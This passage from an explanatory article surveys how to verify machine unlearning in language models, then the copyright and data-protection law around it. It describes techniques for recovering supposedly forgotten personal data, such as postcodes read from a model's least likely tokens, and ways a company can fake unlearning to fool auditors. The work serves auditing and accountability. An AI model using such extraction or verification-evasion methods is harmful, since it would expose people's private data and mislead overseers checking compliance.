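A successful method should match the reference model's score, which is above zero because a model can predict some of the words in an article it wasn't trained on. Gradient ascent brought the score down to zero, but it also left the model unable to answer questions about anything else.

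The membership score comes from a test that tries to tell forgotten articles from articles that none of the models had seen:

score = (AUC after unlearning − AUC of the reference model) / AUC of the reference model

A large negative score means that the forgotten articles are unusually predictable to the model. A large positive score means that they are less predictable than text the model was never trained on, which also reveals that it once trained on them. The reference model's AUC was 0.47, so a score of 105.8% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, and a tester could pick out the forgotten articles almost perfectly. The model ruined by gradient ascent came closest to the reference on this criterion, so a good membership score means little by itself.

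Lee and colleagues also tried forget sets of up to 3.3 million tokens and four unlearning requests in a row. Performance on other material got worse in both cases. The songwriter's request is far smaller, but a company that unlearns one catalogue after another could see the same decline.

### What the other tests can show

Most outsiders have no reference model. They can prompt the chatbot for the lyrics, and if it doesn't recite them, they know that those prompts fail on that version of the product. They can't tell whether the failure is due to the model or to a filter.

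Repeated sampling can estimate an upper limit on how often a model recites the data. If a tester makes n independent attempts to elicit it and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%, so the model could still recite the data up to 3,000 times in a million requests. The limit applies only to the prompts and settings tested.

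A company can compare how predictable the lyrics were to the model before and after unlearning. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose this as evidence that a company could offer to the person who made the request. They calculate

G = average of [log p(token) before − log p(token) after]

over the tokens of an answer. If G is high for the songwriter's material and near zero for everyone else's, the company has changed how the model handles hers. Eight of eleven unlearning methods passed this test on the invented authors of TOFU. None of the eleven also forgot the material, kept the model's other abilities and avoided revealing what it had unlearned.

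The paper's remedy shows how weak this evidence can be. If G is too low, further training pushes G towards 6 for the forgotten material, making each token about 400 times less likely than before. The deployed system then drafts answers with the original model and uses the altered one to reject drafts that contain forgotten content. A company could therefore show the songwriter a high G while still running the model that learned her songs.

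Inspecting a model's internal signals makes some ways of faking data removal harder. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two fake removal methods for image classifiers. One changes only the classifier's last layer. The other leaves the model unchanged, recognises the exact pictures in the removal request and returns predictions borrowed from pictures the model had never trained on. The fake methods passed checks based on outputs about 97% of the time.

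Zhou and colleagues then compared the signals inside the classifier before and after the supposed unlearning. They measured the change in four ways and accepted a claim only if at least two measures changed clearly more for the pictures requested for removal than for similar ones. This test rejected over 99% of the fakes. However, the auditor needs both versions of the model and has to run them on software that reports their signals accurately.

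Passing the test shows that the model processes the items requested for removal differently, but the model may still hold the information. For example, circuit breaking scrambles a language model's internal signals. A model altered this way might well pass until a little fine-tuning on harmless data undid the change.

Testers can also measure how fast a model relearns the material. If the model needs as much training as one that never saw the songs, that is good evidence that little remains for that kind of training to recover. Fast relearning is only weak evidence that the model kept the songs, since any model can learn a song quickly. A better test is to train the model on 20 of the songwriter's 40 songs and check whether it can then reproduce the other 20. If it can, and the two halves share no lines, the model must have kept the songs it wasn't retrained on.

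### Recovering forgotten postcodes

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave an auditor full access to models after unlearning. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, to memorise these details. They then used five methods to make the models forget one type of detail for 5 or 20 people.

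The auditor knew what form the missing answer took. To recover a postcode, they gave the model the words "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is" and considered only letters or only digits at each position. They then picked the least likely option:

next token = the v in V with the lowest P(v | question and answer so far)

Choosing the least likely tokens from V, the set of allowed tokens, can recover data that unlearning was meant to remove, because gradient ascent can push the correct answer to the bottom of the model's ranking. When asked for a postcode in the normal way, one unlearned model replied with a meaningless string of digits, but its least likely tokens spelled the correct postcode, N5J2E7.

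That model had unlearned the data by gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other data. In ordinary use it scored 100% for forgetting postcodes, but the auditor recovered nearly 97% of the postcode data. That figure apparently refers to characters rather than whole postcodes, because the test covered only five people and the score counts wrong characters.

Another method trains the model to say it doesn't know. For this method, the auditor picked the most likely allowed option instead. The table shows the average error for the 7-billion-parameter model, where 0% means every answer was correct.

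| Detail | Error in ordinary answers | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

NPO resisted recovery better. Simple recovery barely worked, but a wider search that kept many candidates came closer to the true postcodes than the same number of random guesses did, so some trace of the data remained. Rounding the parameters to fewer digits recovered little by itself.

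Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on data that left out the forgotten details. Picking the least likely options didn't consistently improve this model's answers, which is strong evidence that the auditor was recovering information from the other models and not just guessing well.

It helped that the auditor knew which unlearning method the researchers had used, and therefore whether to look at the top or the bottom of the ranking. The technique also suits Susan's phone number better than the songwriter's lyrics, because a digit has only ten possible values, while the next token of a song could be any of tens of thousands, many of them about equally unlikely.

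### Why the parameters can't prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a perfect inspection of the parameters couldn't prove that a company had removed an item. Developers train on small batches of data and update the parameters by the average of the changes each item would make. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose the songwriter's lyric would move a parameter by +3 and another text in the batch would move it by −1, for an average of +1. Two other texts that would each move it by +1 would produce the same update.

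If every batch with the lyric has such a substitute, training without the lyric can reach the same parameters. The same model would then count both as trained on the lyric and as never trained on it. A company asked for a model that could have come from training without the lyric could hand over the old one unchanged.

A training log doesn't solve the problem. Such a log records saved copies of the model and the batch used at each step, and an auditor checks that

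‖w(t+1) − g(w(t), x(t))‖ ≤ tolerance

where w(t) is the set of parameters at step t, x(t) is the batch and g is the update rule. The auditor needs some tolerance because different hardware gives slightly different results. Thudi and colleagues show that a company can leave the saved copies alone and swap the batches in the log for substitutes. They call this forging. They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, choosing the best substitute from many random batches. With 1,000 pictures per batch, the error was about one millionth.

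They conclude that a company can prove unlearning only by showing that it ran a suitable procedure under outside scrutiny.

The argument is a convincing objection to proof from parameters alone, but forging a song would be much harder than forging a digit. The digit dataset contains thousands of similar pictures, whereas few texts other than copies of a distinctive verse would change a model in the same way. If a chatbot recites that verse, the company can't plausibly claim that training on unrelated text produced the same parameters.

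### Cheating with a genuine training record

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, consider that forging strategy unrealistic, but they found another way to cheat. The company retrains without the deleted items but replaces each one, wherever it appeared in a batch, with the most similar item that remains. An auditor who reruns the training can reproduce every step exactly and will find no deleted item in the log, yet the new model still learns much of what the deleted items would have taught it. For lyrics, the replacement might be a fan's transcription that the forget set missed.

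The same trick defeats a check in which someone plants examples with deliberately wrong labels in the training data, asks the company to unlearn them and sees whether the model still repeats the errors. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, also describes WaterDrum, which puts a fingerprint in text so that outsiders can test a language model. Such methods need preparation before training, so they can't verify the removal of a song that is already in the model.

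Zhang and colleagues describe two stronger kinds of record. The first comes from running the unlearning inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that shields a computation from tampering. The second consists of cryptographic proofs of each step. Both can show that the company ran a stated program on stated data, with no need for a tolerance. But neither shows by itself that the company chose the batches honestly or that the data contains no other copies of the song. Thudi and colleagues likewise expect verifiable computation to need additional controls on where the data comes from.

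### What an outside auditor could ask for

If a company claims only that its chatbot no longer recites the songs, an auditor can test the product with prompts the company hasn't seen. Each test will miss some failures. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) therefore models an audit as a series of uncertain tests, with penalties if they find a violation. If each test caught a violation 30% of the time, ten independent tests would catch it 97% of the time. But if each also had a 1% false alarm rate, an innocent company would face about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

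For a claim of removal, an auditor could ask for:

- Search access to the data behind the new model, including the fine-tuning data, and the rule the company used to find copies.
- A cryptographic hash of that data, published before training. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
- A batch order set by a random number that the company didn't choose, which should prevent it from picking convenient substitutes.
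- Saved copies of the model from throughout the training run, and permission to rerun parts of it.
- A list of older models whose answers or user preferences went into the new one, as happened with Suno's v6.
- The old and new models without their filters, so that the auditor can run recovery tests.

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, but spot checks are cheaper. If a company divides a $9 million run into 1,000 equal parts, an auditor can repeat ten of them, chosen at random, for about $90,000. If a tenth of the parts don't match the record, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

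A company that used unlearning instead of retraining can't provide a record of training without the songs. It can prove that it ran a particular method on a given forget set, and an auditor can try to recover the lyrics. If the auditor fails, the company has good evidence that the method suppresses the lyrics against those attempts, but it hasn't shown that the songs are gone from the model.

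## What the law asks for: lawful training, clean outputs or both

A company that has suppressed the songwriter's lyrics but can't show that they are gone from its model may still have done all she can legally demand, depending on her claim. Under copyright law alone, she could object that the company copied her songs to train the chatbot, that the model is a copy of them, or that the chatbot recites them to users. A filter can stop the chatbot from reciting the lyrics, but it can't change how the company trained the model, and courts disagree about whether a model can be a copy at all.

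### The argument that later repairs cure nothing

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that no filter or unlearning method can make unlawful training lawful afterwards. Their argument about copyright has four steps:

1. A developer that downloads a work without permission, or loads it into a computer's memory for training, makes a copy, and no exception to copyright excuses this.
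2. The infringement is complete at that moment.
3. The model's weights (its parameters) may be a further copy. In American law, a copy is something stable from which people can perceive the work, if necessary with the help of a machine.
4. Filters and unlearning affect only what the model produces later, so they can't undo the infringement.

For the second step, they compare the developer to a thief who returns stolen goods. The thief may get a lighter punishment, but the theft still happened.

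The paper's target is an assumption it calls output equivalence, which is that a model with the same outputs as a clean model is legally as good as a clean one. Utsunomiya and colleagues grant developers the best possible case:

P*(y | x) = P_retrained(y | x) for every prompt x and output y

Here P* describes the repaired model, and P_retrained describes one trained from scratch without the disputed data. They argue that a developer who achieved this would still be liable for the original copying.

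The second step is convincing, but it counts against retraining as much as against filters. If a company unlawfully copied the songwriter's lyrics in January, training a new model without them in June doesn't make the January copying lawful. The completed-act argument is therefore a reason to get permission before training, but not a reason to prefer removal to suppression afterwards.

Unlike a filter, retraining can still end any copying that continues inside the model and make the developer give up what it gained. Utsunomiya and colleagues stress the second effect, because a company that deletes its source files after training keeps a better model and a head start on its competitors. They recommend that developers save the model often during training, as SISA does, so that they can resume from a version not yet trained on the disputed data.

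The third step fits poorly with the assumption of perfect equivalence. If no prompt gets more of a song out of the repaired model than out of a clean one, it is hard to see how a machine could still recover the song from it. Further training might bring the song back, but a court would then have to decide whether that recovered a copy or made a new one. The step is a much stronger argument against a filter, since the model behind the filter can still produce the lyrics.

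### When training is lawful

The first step is the most disputed, because courts have accepted exceptions. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of protected works without permission, depending partly on their purpose and their effect on the market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training Claude on authors' books was fair use. He also found that the company had infringed copyright by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite the ruling for its treatment of pirated books, but they don't discuss its finding that the training was fair use.

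Another American judge found fair use the same month in Kadrey v. Meta, though he stressed that the plaintiffs had presented little evidence of harm to their market. Neither ruling binds other courts. Utsunomiya and colleagues also cite a 2024 Hamburg judgment about LAION's image dataset, but the photographer who brought that case lost because the court applied an exception for scientific research.

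If the training was lawful, the songwriter's complaint is only about outputs. But outputs can also affect whether the training was lawful. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany. According to DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, which reproduces the court's press release, the judges applied American law to the training because it took place in the United States. They rejected fair use because the songs reappeared in Suno's outputs. They considered Bartz and Kadrey different because the models in those cases had not given users substantial parts of the training data.

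On this reasoning, a filter that works from the first day could help a developer defend its training, which contradicts the claim that only the origin of the data matters. A filter added after a complaint would presumably help less, because by then the model has already reproduced the songs. But American courts don't have to follow a German court's reading of American law, and the judgment is not final.

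European law has its own exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, considered it on 3 November 2026 in a case between Google and Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. He advised the court not to decide the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. But he thought the exception would in principle cover training if the developer had lawful access and the rightsholder had not opted out, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026).

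Szpunar took a stricter view of answers that Gemini based on articles it had retrieved from the web. These answers may infringe if they reuse an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* reports that he would hold the provider responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Retraining would not prevent this, because the text comes from the retrieved articles rather than the training data.

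His opinion concerns a special right for press publishers and doesn't bind the court, though the court usually follows its advisers. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expected a ruling in the coming months. If the court extends his approach to lyrics, a songwriter who never opted out may have no claim over training but a good claim when the model recites the lyrics. The company's best defense against that claim would be an effective filter.

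Contracts can restrict training even where copyright doesn't. If the songwriter's website terms forbid scraping, a developer that accepted them and scraped anyway may have broken a contract, and suppressing the outputs wouldn't undo that. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 2015 European ruling that let a database owner enforce such terms even if copyright didn't protect the database. Like a robots.txt file, her terms cover only her own site.

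### Whether a model contains a copy

Two courts answered this question differently within days of each other in November 2025, and one of them, in Munich, returned to it in the Suno case.

| Case | Court and date | Does the model contain a copy? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | London, 4 November 2025 | No | Getty has permission to appeal |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich, November 2025 | Yes, of nine sets of lyrics | OpenAI has appealed |
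| GEMA v. Suno | Munich, 31 July 2026 | Yes, of music from six songs | Not final |

In the OpenAI case, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. Simple requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics by title, produced large parts of the originals almost unchanged. The court found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that the judges held that lyrics stored as numerical probabilities are a reproduction, and did not require GEMA to show where in the model they were stored.

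The court also refused to apply the text-mining exception. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* summarises the court's reasoning that memorising a work goes beyond preparing data for analysis and interferes with the owner's right to exploit it. OpenAI disputes that its models store copies and says they learn statistical relationships and use these to generate new answers, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, as reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de.

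Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Stability AI didn't deny copying Getty's pictures during training, but its witnesses testified that the copying took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. Getty dropped that part of its case, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. It still claimed that the company had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports that the judge rejected this claim because an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the work, and this model never had.

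The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI: Focus On Trade Mark Infringement*. The Court of Appeal will hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show the court a chatbot reciting particular songs. Getty mainly argued that the model could be an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, even if it contained none of the pictures. Models memorise some works and not others, so a court could reasonably find a copy of a famous chorus in one model and no copy of a given photograph in another. But the courts do describe models differently, and OpenAI's argument in Munich resembles the London judge's description.

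The Suno judgment extends the Munich approach to melodies. GEMA gave the generator the original lyrics, a musical style and the title, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court found the original music recognisable in the results and concluded that Suno's v3.5 and v4 models contained it. It also held Suno responsible for the outputs, rejecting the defence that GEMA's prompts had caused them.

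If higher courts accept this approach, a filter won't be enough in Germany, because the model behind it would still contain the songs. The developer wouldn't necessarily have to retrain, though. The Munich judges asked whether the songs were reproducible from the model, so unlearning might be enough if it made the lyrics impossible to recover. Even retraining might fail the test if the developer deleted only exact copies and the new model could still reproduce the chorus from quotations. The legal test would then fall somewhere between suppression and removal, and the company would need to test whether the lyrics can be recovered with filters off, as an auditor would.

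### What Anthropic had to destroy

The Bartz case settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment and adds that Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing.

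The settlement didn't require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the company had stated that no part of either library was in the training data of its commercially released models. If so, retraining those models would have removed nothing that came from the pirated files. Some objectors asked for Anthropic's models to be deleted, but the judge overruled them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Piracy Settlement Gets Final Approval*.

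In the settlement, the authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but not about anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) confirms that they also kept every claim about outputs, past and future. Anthropic received no licence for future training, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the authors. An author could therefore accept the money for the pirated copy and still sue if Claude reproduced her book.

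The payment is more than twice the $700 million that a very large training run would cost on the assumptions used earlier. But the authors settled for money and the destruction of files, which may reflect what they could prove, since Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was fair use.

### What a filter is worth in a copyright dispute

A filter can settle the part of a dispute that concerns future outputs. Getty had also claimed that Stable Diffusion's outputs copied its pictures. Getty says it dropped this claim because Stability AI agreed to block the relevant prompts, which removed the need for a court order. The Mondaq article that reports this questions that explanation and suggests that blocking a few prompts was not much of a victory. In the Concord case, Anthropic agreed to keep its lyric guardrails, which served a similar purpose while the dispute over training continued.

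Filters can also affect how much money is at stake. Utsunomiya and colleagues concede that later measures may limit damages, though they don't erase the infringement. In the United States, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets per work, not per output. The notice sent to authors in the Bartz case gave the range as $200 to $150,000 per work. If a company infringed all 40 of the songwriter's songs, the total could be from $8,000 to $6 million. A court might choose a lower figure per song if the company added an effective filter promptly, but the damages would still cover all 40 songs.

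The filter must also catch more than exact wording, because the law protects more than that. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* argues that European copyright can reach similarities in plot, characters and narrative structure, so a model could pass every test for verbatim copying and still infringe. But copyright doesn't generally protect a style as such, so Rutkowski may have no copyright claim over a new picture of a dragon that merely looks as if he had painted it. He would have a stronger claim that Stability AI copied his paintings for training, which suppressing his name in prompts doesn't address.

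### Erasing personal data

In Europe, Susan has rights over her phone number as personal data, even though she doesn't own a copyright in it. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including some for research and the public interest.

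A company can apply Article 17 to its stored training files in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often assume the article also covers trained models, but that question is still open. They consider it extreme to read the article as requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asked, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

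Regulators have disagreed in much the same way as the courts in Munich and London. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that large language models don't store personal data at all, so that people's rights apply to the inputs and outputs of a chatbot but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To call a model anonymous, a developer has to show that two risks are insignificant:

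- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

The developer has to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, which is a demanding test for suppression. A filter on a company's own servers may reduce the second risk, but it does little about the first, especially once people can download the parameters. A model that repeats a postcode when a tester looks at its least likely tokens would probably fail the test.

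The Board was more lenient than Utsunomiya and colleagues about later repairs. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but made it truly anonymous before using it, the Board thought the GDPR would no longer apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach shouldn't make later use unlawful. Regulators could still penalise the original breach. The measures the Board listed range from fines to ordering the developer to erase the unlawfully used data. Where that isn't possible, regulators can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if doing so is proportionate.

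France's regulator, the CNIL, gave developers more practical advice in February 2025. It expects developers that still have the training data to consider retraining, which they can do periodically to cover many requests. If retraining would be disproportionate, they may use other measures, such as output filters, provided they can show that these are effective and robust. The CNIL prefers general rules that stop a model from giving out personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist can expose the names on it, as the block on "David Mayer" did.

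So a filter may satisfy the French regulator, but only as a substitute that the developer has to justify. For Susan's number, that could mean filtering it now and leaving it out of the next training run. The cost of retraining matters here, unlike in the completed-act argument, and a developer that is about to train a new model anyway has a weaker case for relying on a filter.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar compromise to the GDPR. A developer that finds sensitive data in a training set or a model would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to protect the data effectively from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. This would be the clearest legal recognition of suppression so far, but it covers only special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and so wouldn't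 apply to Susan's phone number. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree to the change, and they can amend the text.

### American orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of misleading customers about this use and about whether it deleted the photographs of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and the models it had developed with customers' pictures.

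The FTC obtained similar terms from the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over data one of its apps had collected from children, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. Utsunomiya and colleagues treat the Everalbum case as a precedent for algorithmic disgorgement, in which a company must give up a model built from data it shouldn't have used. They argue that companies would profit from taking such data if, when caught, they only had to delete it and could keep the model.

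That is a good argument about deterrence, but the precedents are narrow. All three companies agreed to the terms in settlements, and none of the cases involved a general-purpose chatbot. The disputed data were central to what Everalbum built, whereas Susan's phone number contributes almost nothing to a language model. A regulator could more easily justify ordering a chatbot's deletion if its developer had deceived millions of users about training on their conversations.

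### Likeness and false accusations

Claims about a person's likeness mostly concern what a model produces. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or image, and some states also protect their voice. If an image model draws the songwriter in an advertisement, she can object to the picture even if the developer kept her photographs out of the training data. Training on her photographs would matter little under this right if the model never drew her.

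Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also allows claims against people who distribute software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. A general image model has many other purposes, so the act applies more clearly to add-ons trained on one woman's photographs. In Europe, the songwriter's photographs are personal data, so she may also have a claim about the training.

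Defamation law likewise requires that someone communicated a false statement to another person. The radio host Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. The judge found, among other things, that the journalist who received the false claim hadn't believed it, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. A developer that leaves a false claim in place after a clear complaint might find it harder to show that it took reasonable care, which is one legal reason to suppress the claim quickly.

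Holmen instead relied on data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. His complaint is still about ChatGPT's answers, so only changing them could give him what he asked for.
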